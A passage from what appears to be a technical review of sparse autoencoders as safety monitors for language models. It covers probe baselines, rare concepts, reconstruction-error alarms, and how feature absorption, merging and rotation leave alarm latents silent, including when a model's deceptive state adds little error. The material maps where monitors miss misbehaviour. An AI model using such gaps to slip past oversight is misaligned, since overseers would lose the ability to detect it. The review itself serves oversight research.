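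Nghiem and colleagues tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from datasets they had not used for calibration. It missed 1.8 percent of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0 percent of the safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.989. They report that it outperformed baselines built on SAE latents and on principal components. One of these baselines used the top seven principal components of the change in activations. It had as many directions as the monitor, but they were selected for variance rather than meaning.

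A single axis accounted for 78.6 percent of the variance in the seven trait readings, and dangerous checkpoints generally lay further along it. But two Llama fine-tuning runs that had moved equally far along this axis gave misaligned answers 4.0 percent and 29.2 percent of the time. A monitor that read only that axis could not have distinguished them, although the full set of seven readings differed. Calibrating the monitor requires measured rates of misalignment, and Nghiem and colleagues caution that it may need recalibrating for a different model or fine-tuning method.

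### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the SAE probe reads | Main baselines on raw activations | Is the SAE probe better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 1 to 50 latents | Dense linear probe | No, especially out of distribution |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 16 or 128 latents at the last token | Best of five last-token methods | On 2.2 percent of tasks |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, pooled | 128 latents over all tokens | Attention and last-token probes | On 8.7 percent of tasks |
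| Tillman and Mossing | 1,000 latents over all tokens | Last-token linear probe | Usually, with mixed transfer |
| Gallifant and colleagues | All latents over all tokens | Last-token linear probe | Usually |
| Goodfire | All latents at each token | XGBoost and attention probes | Yes, except on English alone |
| Wilhelm and colleagues | Principal components of latents | None | Unknown |

Much of the disagreement comes from the baselines. In both Tillman and Mossing's study and Gallifant and colleagues' study, the SAE probe could combine all tokens, but the raw linear probe was limited to one. On the DeepMind task, reading only the token at the end of the user's turn worked about as well as pooling, so pooling gave the latents little advantage. This is probably because the model gathers information about the whole prompt at that token.

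Neither kind of probe consistently does better when the inputs change. SAE probes did worse on new jailbreaks and translated text, but better on Rakuten's real messages. A latent helps only if it responds to the new inputs as it did to the old ones, and the living-room latent did not. Phone numbers and email addresses look much the same in synthetic and real messages, so latents for them may carry over more easily than latents for harmful intent. Goodfire had also trained its SAE on Japanese text, which may have helped.

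Latents can have an advantage when some labels are wrong, because SAE training doesn't use labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical text that often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset. Three language models, by majority vote, judged 25 percent of a sample of those labels to be wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on the original labels, though over all sentences the two were about equal. Goodfire found SAE probes generally more robust when it corrupted some of the training labels, but Kantamneni and colleagues saw no such benefit on average when they flipped labels at random. The advantage may be greater for systematic errors, which a probe can learn as if they were part of the task.

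Latents can also help researchers correct a dataset before they train a probe. In an early version of the DeepMind study, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected differences like this one, which probably helped the dense probe transfer so well. Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and reading the passages it scored highest. But they found the job considerably easier with existing SAE tools, and this method may miss a flaw that is only the probe's second or third most important cue.

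### Probes in production

Rakuten now uses the SAE probes on messages to its agents, which Goodfire describes as the first known business use of SAEs in guardrails for a language model. The misuse probes that Kramár and colleagues designed for Gemini read raw activations. In both cases the developers knew what they wanted to detect and could collect or generate labelled examples, so they could judge a probe by how well it detected the target, regardless of FVE. At Rakuten, reconstruction only supplied the 32,768 candidate features, and a supervised classifier learned which of them to use.

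An overseer with labels should probably start with a dense probe or an attention probe, and add latents if they improve detection on data that resembles real traffic. Starting from reconstruction makes more sense without labels, but these studies offer little support for it because nearly all of them used labels to choose or weight the latents. This favored SAEs, since a dictionary only had to contain good latents for researchers to find them using the labels. An overseer who instead ranked the same latents by their contribution to reconstruction would probably have detected fewer harmful requests than Smith and colleagues did with their 20 latents.

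## Rare concepts and the part that is not reconstructed

An overseer can use labels to find a good latent only if the dictionary contains one. For rare concepts it often doesn't, because SAE training minimises average error, and a concept that almost never occurs barely affects that average.

### One token in a million

Suppose a concept occurs on a fraction p of tokens, and leaving it out of the reconstruction adds a² to the squared error on those tokens. Giving it a latent then lowers the average error by

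p × a²

If the activations are scaled to a total variance of 1 and a prominent concept (a² = 0.1) occurs on one token in a million, its latent lowers the average error by 0.0000001. This raises an FVE of 0.8 to 0.8000001.

Using that latent for something common lowers the average error more. Suppose a concept occurs on 1 percent of tokens and already has a latent. If splitting this latent into two more precise ones lowers the error on those tokens by 0.001, the average falls by 0.00001, a hundred times as much as it would from giving the rare concept a latent. A dictionary of limited size therefore tends to fill up with variations on common concepts before it includes the rare one. This problem differs from that of the faint deception signal in the three-coordinate example, because the rare concept produces a large signal whenever it is present.

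Rarity reduces a latent's reconstruction benefit and its sparsity penalty in the same proportion, so the penalty does not explain why rare concepts are left out. A latent for a rare concept can still lower the training loss, but only slightly, and the number of latents is fixed. There are also few examples to learn from. With 4,096 tokens in a batch, the concept appears in about one batch in 244.

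An SAE may need a very large dictionary to capture rare concepts. If the most common concept occurs on nearly every token, the second on half of them, the third on a third and so on, the millionth occurs on one token in a million. An SAE that learned concepts strictly in order of frequency would need a million latents to reach it. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites a similar estimate from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, that capturing a concept found once in a billion tokens may take a billion latents. The real order can't be this strict, because concepts also differ in how much they add to an activation.

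*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) describes an example from the same work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but Anthropic found latents for only about 60 percent of them among the 34 million in its dictionary. SAEs trained on artificial data with known features also recover the frequent features first.

### Training on one domain

One remedy is to train on a collection of text selected so that the rare concept appears more often. If the concept is a thousand times as common there, leaving it out adds a thousand times as much to the average reconstruction error.

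Muhamed and colleagues started with a 16,384-latent SAE for Gemma 2B and a sample of only 9,200 tokens from physics papers. They searched a large web collection for passages similar to the sample, gathered 13.9 million tokens and continued training the SAE on them. At the same L0, the physics SAE's reconstructions preserved the model's predictions on physics papers better than those of an SAE fine-tuned on the whole collection. The physics SAE's latents also covered more of the rare words in physics. Results on toxic text were similar.

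The measure of rare words is indirect. It counts a word as covered if it is among the ten next tokens that some latent makes most likely. But a latent that promotes the word "boson" may not be good at detecting passages about bosons.

They also tried a loss that gives extra weight to badly reconstructed tokens. For N tokens with losses L₁ to L_N, it is

tilted loss = (1/t) ln[(exp(tL₁) + … + exp(tL_N)) / N]

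When t is close to zero, this is the ordinary average, and when t is very large, it approaches the largest single loss. Suppose 999 tokens have a loss of 1 and one token has a loss of 10. The ordinary average gives that one token 0.1 percent of the weight in each training step, while t = 1 gives it 89 percent. Muhamed and colleagues report that this weighting improves the detection of rare concepts, though it makes the latents somewhat less precise. But the extra weight goes to any token with a large error, including garbled text, and a concept that is both rare and faint gets none of it.

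In the most practical test, a classifier had learned to tell professors from nurses using short biographies of only male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender. Removing gender information with the specialised SAEs raised accuracy for the group it classified least accurately by 12.5 percent. Muhamed and colleagues used labelled biographies to choose which latents to remove, so the test shows that the dictionary contained useful latents, but not that an overseer could find them without labels.

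O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs from scratch on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers and compared them with Gemma Scope, Google's general-purpose SAEs for the same Gemma 2 models. At every L0, the medical SAEs explained roughly 15 to 20 percent more variance. They had latents for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis and loss of taste, while the Gemma Scope latents shown for comparison included ones for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

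This comparison favours the medical SAEs because it uses the kind of text they were built for. Some of the gain may also come from the uniform question-and-answer format, which a general SAE would not necessarily represent well. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires. That is too strong, since an SAE with a high FVE on medical text could still lack a feature for a particular disease, for the same reason that one with a high FVE on web text can lack a feature for a particular borough.

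Conversation may be the relevant domain for safety. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that SAEs had latents for refusing requests when trained on chat data, but not when trained on pretraining text. However, chat data closed only about half the gap in the DeepMind jailbreak study, so choosing the right kind of text is not enough.

All these SAEs give up some generality, because with a fixed number of latents, the capacity for medicine or physics has to come from other subjects. They can also specialise more narrowly than intended. When Muhamed and colleagues trained repeatedly on their small physics sample, results improved on physics papers but worsened on physics instructions. An overseer also has to choose the domain beforehand. This is less demanding than labelling examples of a behaviour, but it gives up part of reconstruction's original appeal, which was that it might reveal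 problems nobody had thought of.

### Choosing an SAE by the concepts it separates

Developers can also leave the reconstruction loss alone and change how they choose among finished SAEs. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAIL*, did this for four subjects: politics, pornography, violence and terror. They wrote 10,000 pairs of queries, in which one query contains a concept and the other is as similar as possible without it. For each latent, they computed

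freq = share of pairs in which the latent is active on the first query but not the second

An SAE scores well if many of its latents have a frequency above 0.25. Scoring SAEs this way takes far less work than labelling every latent in every SAE.

They trained TopK SAEs with 20,480 latents on an MLP in the middle of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using queries and responses about the four subjects. They then labelled the safety-related latents in each SAE to check whether the score had predicted their number.

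| Active latents per token | Squared error | Increase in model's loss | Latents with freq above 0.25 | Labelled safety latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 0.124 | 130 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 0.069 | 406 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 0.048 | 215 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 0.020 | 25 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 3 | 0 |

The SAE with the best reconstruction has no safety latents, but it is an extreme case, because rebuilding an activation of only 2,048 numbers from 2,000 latents is almost trivial. The rows above it are more informative. Going from 20 to 200 active latents improves the reconstruction and increases the number of safety latents. Beyond 200, the reconstruction keeps improving but the safety latents disappear.

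Weng and colleagues suggest that safety concepts occupy a small part of the activation space, and that less sparse SAEs devote fewer latents to that part. Part of the decline may instead come from counting latents only as on or off. Suppose latents activated at random, and one counted as active on a query if it activated on any token. On a query of 20 tokens, each latent would be active 18 percent of the time with 200 active latents per token, and 87 percent of the time with 2,000. In the less sparse SAE, most latents would be active on both queries of a pair, so they wouldn't count as separating the pair even if they activated much more strongly on one query. The filter that selects latents for labelling has the same limitation. An alarm with a threshold might still be able to use those latents.

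Having more active latents also did not improve the labels. Activity predicted from the labels had an average correlation of 0.29 with the real activity in the SAE with 200 active latents, compared with 0.37 in the SAE with 20. There were also still gaps in coverage. Three latents that responded to the addresses of adult websites hardly activated on onlyfans.com, although the model identified it as an adult site with high confidence.

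*Safe-SAIL* is a better way to choose an SAE for known risks than a trade-off curve, but it requires pairs of queries that differ only in the concept. These are easy to write for violence but much harder for an intention to deceive, which is a state of the model and not a topic in the query. Weng and colleagues list deceptive alignment among the concerns they have not covered.

An overseer who can't retrain anything can at least rank the latents of an existing SAE in a way that doesn't penalise rarity. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, needed such a ranking to select training examples. If a latent is active on a fraction p of safety prompts and q of general ones, its score is

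ln[p / (1 − p)] − ln[q / (1 − q)]

plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. A latent active on 0.1 percent of safety prompts and 0.001 percent of general ones scores 4.6, while one active on 60 and 50 percent scores 0.4. Subtracting the frequencies directly would rank them the other way round. One of their highest scores went to a latent for biological weapons. The drawback is that a latent which happened to activate on one safety prompt and no general ones can also score highly, and no ranking can find a concept that has no latent.

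### What the remainder consists of

An SAE's remainder contains whatever the dictionary has missed, so it seems a good place to look for missing features. Researchers call it "dark matter". *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* examines it in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 by fitting a matrix B so that Bx is as close as possible to the remainder x − x̂.

The map is linear because the features an SAE misses should contribute a linear function of the activation x to the remainder. If an SAE perfectly reconstructs everything except a few features at right angles to the rest, the remainder is the projection of x onto those features' directions, which is linear in x. The best linear map B explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the remainder, depending on the SAE.

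At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, for SAEs with W latents and an L0 of about 60, the unexplained variance follows

1 − FVE = 0.186 + 2.708 W^(−0.317)

This gives 0.31 for 16,000 latents and 0.22 for a million. Adding the linear prediction Bx to the reconstruction leaves about 0.122 unexplained at every width. The unexplained variance therefore has three parts. The first shrinks from 0.125 to 0.033 as dictionaries grow over this range, and probably consists of features that larger SAEs learn. The second, about 0.064, is linearly predictable but would remain even with unlimited latents, perhaps because it comes from features that are active too often for a sparse dictionary to represent. The remaining 0.122 is not linearly predictable.

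This nonlinear part doesn't appear to consist of ordinary features that a wider dictionary would capture. New SAEs trained on it left 59 percent of its variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for SAEs trained on the linear part, and their latents were somewhat harder to interpret. A weak encoder isn't the main cause either, since gradient pursuit with the same dictionary barely reduced the nonlinear part. The nonlinear part still matters to the model, because restoring either part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

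The constant 0.122 was extrapolated from one layer, and at some other layers the nonlinear part shrank a little as SAEs grew. But the results from the medical SAEs fit the general picture. They left a smaller remainder than Gemma Scope did, and less of it was linearly predictable, as expected if they had learned more of the features in their domain.

For an overseer, the main limitation of these measures is that they are all shares of variance. By the earlier estimate, a thousand missing concepts that each occur on one token in a million would add only 0.0001 to the unexplained variance. The amount of dark matter, whether small or large, therefore doesn't show whether an SAE is missing them. An overseer with labelled examples of a behaviour can check more directly by training one probe on the reconstruction and another on the remainder. If the probe on the remainder detects the behaviour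 much better, the SAE has left out something the overseer needs.

### Reconstruction error as an alarm

Perhaps the size of the remainder is useful even if nobody can interpret its contents. An SAE learns to rebuild ordinary activations, so an unusually large error might signal an unusual input. The alarm would be

flag the input if ‖x − x̂‖² > τ

for some threshold τ. This needs no labels and, in principle, no idea of what might go wrong. The approach is an old one. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, describes a family of methods that assume a model trained on normal data will rebuild normal samples better than anomalies. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, includes such a detector but warns that a flexible autoencoder can also rebuild unfamiliar inputs with low error.

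Language models add a further difficulty because reconstruction error varies a great deal even on ordinary text. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear probe on the activation explained 70 to 95 percent of the variation in the squared length of the part the SAE did not reconstruct. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. A fixed error threshold would therefore tend to flag tokens that are always hard to reconstruct. An overseer could subtract the probe's prediction from the error and flag only the excess, which would at least remove this predictable variation.

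Testing the alarm requires text that is clearly unfamiliar to the model, and *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) points out that training on web-scale data blurs that boundary. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, got around this by training a small model on simple stories that contained no typos, and then adding typos to new stories. Their "energy score" combines the reconstruction error with the activity of rare latents:

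energy = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ ln[(1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ]

Here s is the median error on the training data, zᵢ is the strength of latent i and pᵢ is how often it activates on the training data. A latent that activates half the time adds nothing, while one that activates one time in a thousand adds 6.9 times its strength.

The mean score was 527.9 on clean stories and 568.7 on the same stories with typos in half the words. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped substantially with those of the clean stories. The score is useful, because fine-tuning on the typo-filled stories with the highest scores made the model more robust than fine-tuning on those with the lowest. But it is a poor measure of reconstruction error. If s scales the error as the formula indicates, a typical token's error contributes about 1, so nearly all of a score above 500 must come from the latents, unless a few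 tokens have very large errors.

Suresh and colleagues also studied jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B, using the 100 latents most correlated with a jailbreak's success. On average, 10.2 of these were active in successful jailbreaks and 5.3 in unsuccessful ones. Some of this difference follows from how they picked the latents, though successful jailbreaks also had more active latents overall. Both groups were attacks, so the comparison doesn't show how many harmless prompts an alarm would flag.

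There is also weak evidence that unfamiliar text need not produce large errors. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) evaluates SAEs on encyclopedia articles, which differ from the chat and web text the SAEs were trained on, and finds high loss recovered on both kinds of text. The evidence is weak because loss recovered is nearly always high and encyclopedia articles are not very unusual.

The results for image classifiers are better, but they don't rely on reconstruction error either. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on several layers of a classifier and kept only the encoders. They scored each image by comparing its latents with the average latents for the class that the classifier predicted. On one classifier, the average AUROC for unfamiliar kinds of images was 0.924, against 0.894 for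 the best of seven other methods. On another, the lead was only 0.896 to 0.893. Handwritten digits were easy to tell from the photographs used in training (0.986 on the first classifier), but the AUROC for the hardest set of unfamiliar photographs was 0.726.

Misbehaviour by a language model may be more like those photographs than like the digits. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tests several unsupervised anomaly scores on models deliberately given quirks. On a set of science questions, the scores' AUROCs, averaged over layers, ranged from about 0.42 to 0.57, which is close to guessing. None of the scores used reconstruction error, and other datasets may be easier, but the result is a reason to doubt that misbehaviour stands out.

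Even an alarm that reliably detected unusual inputs would mostly flag harmless ones, such as typos, poems and rare languages. Suppose one input in 10,000 is dangerous, and the alarm flags half of those and 1 percent of the rest. Then only about one in 200 flagged inputs would be dangerous.

A small error doesn't prove safety either. A model can deceive using familiar words and features, and the state that makes the text deceptive may add very little to the error. Suppose the squared error on ordinary tokens averages 20 with a standard deviation of 5, and the deceptive state adds 1. If the errors follow a bell curve, an alarm based on the error has an AUROC of only 0.56. Adding dangerous text to an SAE's training data weakens the alarm further, because the SAE then reconstructs the activations on such text well. The added training is still worthwhile if the overseer monitors the new latents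 instead of relying on the error.

The reconstruction error is more useful as a warning about the SAE itself. When the error is unusually large, the active latents account for less of the activation than usual, so the absence of alarms on those latents is less reassuring. An overseer could send such inputs to a probe on the raw activations or to a text monitor.

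## Whether good reconstruction finds the model's own features

A dictionary can preserve every signal an overseer needs even if no single latent represents any of them. The third premise rules this out because it requires the information to be in individual features that a monitor can read and a person can name.

### Rotated copies of a dictionary

The problem is simplest without sparsity. Let W be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, so that the latents are z = Wᵀx and the reconstruction is WWᵀx. Now rotate the columns among themselves with a k-by-k rotation matrix Q, which gives a new dictionary W′ = WQ. Because QQᵀ is the identity,

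W′W′ᵀx = WQQᵀWᵀx = WWᵀx

The two dictionaries reconstruct every possible input identically, so reconstruction error can't distinguish them, however much data is used. Yet their latents differ, since z′ = Qᵀz. Gupte and colleagues point out that a probe on all the latents would not reveal the difference either. For any weights a on the old latents, the weights Qᵀa on the new ones give the same predictions.

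A rotation can make an alarm on one latent much less accurate, as in the earlier 45-degree example, and it can spread the signal across more than two latents. Suppose one of 100 latents is +1 when the model deceives and −1 when it does not, while the other 99 independently follow bell curves with variance 1. A rotation can spread the signal so evenly that every latent has an AUROC of about 0.56.

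### How far sparsity removes the freedom

A sparsity penalty favours the features' own directions when features tend to occur separately, but the mathematical guarantees are narrow. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that even with a known dictionary, an activation has a unique sparse code only under conditions such as low mutual coherence. The mutual coherence μ is the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between any two directions in the dictionary. By a classical bound, no other code with k or fewer active latents gives the same activation if

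k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

For 16,384 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, μ is about 0.12, so the bound guarantees a unique code only when at most four latents are active. SAEs commonly have between 20 and 200 active. The bound describes the worst case, so many codes with more active latents are unique too. But a trained dictionary usually has latents for closely related concepts, and their directions are much closer together than random ones.

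Developers also have to learn the dictionary. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the data determine the features if each activation contains few features, their directions are well separated, and different features rarely occur together. The proof needs no assumptions about how the data were generated or how many features there are. The co-occurrence condition is the least plausible of the three for language, because French words appear with French topics and legal terms with formal grammar.

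### Merging and absorption

Suppose two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) often occur together, with strengths 3 and 4. Two separate latents reconstruct the activation (3, 4) exactly, with strengths that add up to 7. A single merged latent along (0.6, 0.8) also reconstructs it exactly, with a strength of 5, so it is sparser in both the number of active latents and their total strength. When the merged latent is active, the latent for the second feature is zero even though that feature is present at a strength of 4, so a monitor on that latent raises no alarm.

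The error is hard to notice because the dictionary may still contain separate latents that activate when each feature occurs alone. Suppose the first feature is chemistry and the second is a request for a weapon. The weapons latent still activates on requests about guns and knives, so an overseer who reads the passages that activate it will find that they all fit its label. It doesn't activate on requests about chemical weapons, so those requests don't appear among the passages.

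Merging helps less when the strengths vary. For the activation (4, 3), the merged latent leaves a squared error of 1.96. With a penalty of λ for each active latent, the total loss is 1.96 + λ for the merged latent alone and 2λ for the separate latents, so the merged latent gives the lower loss only if λ is above 1.96.

Hierarchies cause a more stubborn problem, called absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a latent for female names alongside a more specific one for "Lily". Sparsity pushes the general latent to become "female name except for Lily". Let p be the direction for female names and c a perpendicular direction for what is special about Lily, so that "Mary" gives the activation p and "Lily" gives p + c. If the Lily latent takes over a fraction α of the general feature, it points along αp + c, and the latents' strengths on "Lily" add up to

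(1 − α) + √(1 + α²)

This sum is 2 with no absorption, 1.62 at α = 0.5 and 1.41 at α = 1, where the general latent stops activating. The reconstruction is perfect throughout. An L1 penalty therefore favours every increase in absorption, while a limit on the number of active latents favours absorption only at α = 1, when a latent becomes free to represent something else. *C²R* (2026) proves a similar result for both the L1 penalty and TopK. Unlike the merged latent, the absorbed dictionary still reconstructs perfectly when strengths vary from name to name, as long as the size of c relative to p stays the same.

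Silent latents of this kind exist in real dictionaries. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model passages that activate a latent, had it write ten similar ones and counted how many of those activated the latent. They tested 2,061 latents from a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million. Of the 1,347 with excellent interpretability scores, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. People rated 79 percent of the passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83 percent of real examples, so the new passages were mostly fair tests.

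Most of the readable latents passed, and absorption is only one possible reason for the failures. But Tian and colleagues excluded about four fifths of the latents they sampled, because they were too rare or did not activate on shortened passages. The failure rate could be higher among the rare latents that an overseer cares about. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew in all seven SAE designs they tested, although wider dictionaries reconstruct better.

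### When the objective favours the wrong features

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, a 2026 analysis, shows that some of these failures can persist even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, because the objective itself can favour merged or split latents. Splitting replaces a general latent with several specific ones, such as one for commas and one for question marks but none for punctuation in general. Absorption and differences between dictionaries from run to run arise in sequence, because each latent changes what remains for the next to explain.

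The same analysis distinguishes recovering a feature's direction from recovering when the feature is active. In the Lily example, the general latent can have exactly the right direction and still fail to activate on "Lily". Conversely, if two features always occur together, a merged latent activates at exactly the right times but has the wrong direction for either one. An overseer who wants to change a feature needs the right direction, but an alarm has to activate at the right times. Researchers who score a dictionary only by its directions could therefore approve a latent that makes a poor alarm.

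*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on artificial data, each with 256 true features, some of them nested, as Lily is within female names. In theory, nesting should have forced features to merge, but they never did, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. The reconstruction error was close to the minimum possible, yet the SAEs matched only 0.42 percent of the true features, because they spread each activation over about ten times too many latents. Absorption is evidently not the only reason good reconstruction can coexist with wrong latents, and fixing it would not have helped here.

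### Three of 3,200 features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested recovery under conditions that should have suited SAEs. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and built each activation from about 20 of them, chosen independently. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs reached an FVE of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, had latents that matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent of the features.

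In a more realistic setting, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs had an FVE of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the other three recovered between 7 and 9 percent. Those three found almost only the most common features. The same bias towards frequent concepts leaves rare ones out of real dictionaries.

This space is very crowded. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.1, so 20 active features of strength 1 together disturb a reading along any other direction by almost 0.5. Even a monitor that read along the true directions would get readings above 1 for about 55 absent features and about 10 of the 20 present ones. Real models may be less crowded. Still, TopK succeeded, so the data were sufficient to find the directions, and an overseer could not have told from an FVE of 0.67 that the other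 SAEs had missed them.

The FVE was more informative when Korznikov and colleagues compared the four designs on SynthSAEBench, the artificial benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active latents, the FVEs of TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka were 0.90, 0.84, 0.80 and 0.77. The average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent fell in the same order, from 0.64 to 0.31. Better reconstruction may therefore be some evidence of better features among SAEs of equal width and sparsity, but it is not dependable, since matching pursuit had the best reconstruction and poor features on the same benchmark.

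### Random directions as a baseline

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that could hardly have learned them. The first keeps the decoder's directions fixed at random values. The second lets training move them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third fixes the encoder's directions instead, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The probes use labels to select the best latents, and guessing would score 0.5.

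| SAE | FVE | Accuracy with one latent | Accuracy with five latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 |
| Decoder kept near random directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 |
| Decoder fixed at random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 |
| Encoder fixed at random directions | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 |

Automated interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose decoder stayed near random directions. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current tests can't show that features are meaningful.

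The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. Across all the models and designs tested, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of FVE and in 21 of 30 with one-latent probes, even though each comparison had only three runs per side. The baselines are also less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature, almost 30 times the typical value for a random direction in this model. Both decoder baselines also leave the encoder free to learn, and the encoder determines when a latent is active, which is what the probes and interpretability scores measure.

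The fixed encoder is the most relevant baseline for a monitor. Its best single latent achieves about 60 percent of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. With labels and tens of thousands of random directions to choose from, a researcher will usually find one that correlates with the target. An overseer should therefore not be impressed that one latent out of 70,000 detects a concept fairly well, unless the best of 70,000 random directions does clearly worse.

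### Too few active latents

The merging example suggests that a low L0 can favor dictionaries that merge separate features. Developers usually treat L0 as a matter of preference, with lower values giving a simpler description and a somewhat worse reconstruction. If only one latent may be active, separate latents can't represent the weaker feature of (3, 4), which leaves a squared error of 9, while a merged latent leaves none. If two may be active, both dictionaries reconstruct (3, 4) perfectly, so reconstruction error doesn't favor merging.

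Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) demonstrate this in *Sparse but Wrong* with five perpendicular features, of which two are present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each acquired a component of the first feature, which was positive when that feature tended to occur with them and negative when it tended not to. The negative case is especially worrying because most pairs of topics exclude each other, so nearly every latent could pick up small components of unrelated features.

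In a test with 50 features, 11 of them present on average, an SAE limited to an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features with the same limit had an error of 4.88. A developer who compared the two by reconstruction at the same L0 would reject the correct one. Too high an L0 also produced some latents that mixed features, but many others remained correct, whereas too low an L0 damaged all of them.

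To find a suitable L0 for a real model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso project activations onto every direction in the dictionary, rank the projections, and look at one near the middle. If latents are pure, most are unrelated to a given input, so this value should be near zero. In the artificial data, it was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Probes on a few latents also worked best at roughly that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

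This agrees with the earlier finding by Kantamneni and colleagues that a higher L0 improves probes, and *Safe-SAIL* also found the most safety latents at an L0 of 200. But there may be no single correct L0. At 750, some latents in Gemma seemed purer than before and others more mixed, probably because the best threshold differs between latents.

### Disagreement between training runs

If SAEs found the model's own features, two training runs on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose, cited by Delisle and Tan, found that runs on Llama 3 8B shared only about 30 percent of their latents. The most important latents seldom recurred in the earlier GPT-2 result, and the same holds for other models with massive activations. In five such models, including GPT-2, runs shared 47 to 63 percent of all latents but only 5 to 11 percent of the 50 whose removal hurt the model's predictions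 most.

Latents that are only partly aligned with the huge first principal component can look important because they help rebuild it. Suppose this component is (10, 0). One latent along (1, 0) can rebuild it with a strength of 10. So can two latents along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with a strength of 6.25, because their second coordinates cancel. If a researcher removes one of the two, the reconstruction becomes (5, −3.75) or (5, 3.75). The large second coordinate was never in the activation, and it makes the removed latent look very important. Delisle and Tan tested this in four models by removing only the part of each top latent that lies outside the first component. This alone caused 88 to 100 percent of the damage.

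Only about 1 percent of latents behave like this, but they are concentrated at the top of a ranking by importance, where an overseer who can read only a few latents would look first. Delisle and Tan excluded every latent whose squared cosine with the first component was at least 0.01, which required no retraining. Runs then shared between 77.5 and 96 percent of the 50 most important remaining latents. Across the whole dictionary, however, removing the first component from training left the shared fraction at 44 to 68 percent, so massive activations explain the disagreement at the top of the ranking but not most of the disagreement elsewhere.

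The amount of training data also affects which latents an SAE learns. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, 5 million tokens were nearly enough for a BatchTopK SAE to preserve the model's predictions, but only 2.2 percent of its latents closely matched one in the large run. With 50 million tokens, 28.9 percent did. Some of the looser matches paired latents for different concepts. In an older ReLU design, for example, a latent for medical words in the small run was matched with one for mathematical expressions and code in the large run.

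These figures may overstate how well separate runs agree. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, both latents have the same position in their dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights, which makes agreement easier. The paper's theorem is consistent with the results. It proves that runs on different amounts of data converge to the same latents, but it needs the separate assumption that all the best solutions share the same features, because low error does not imply this.

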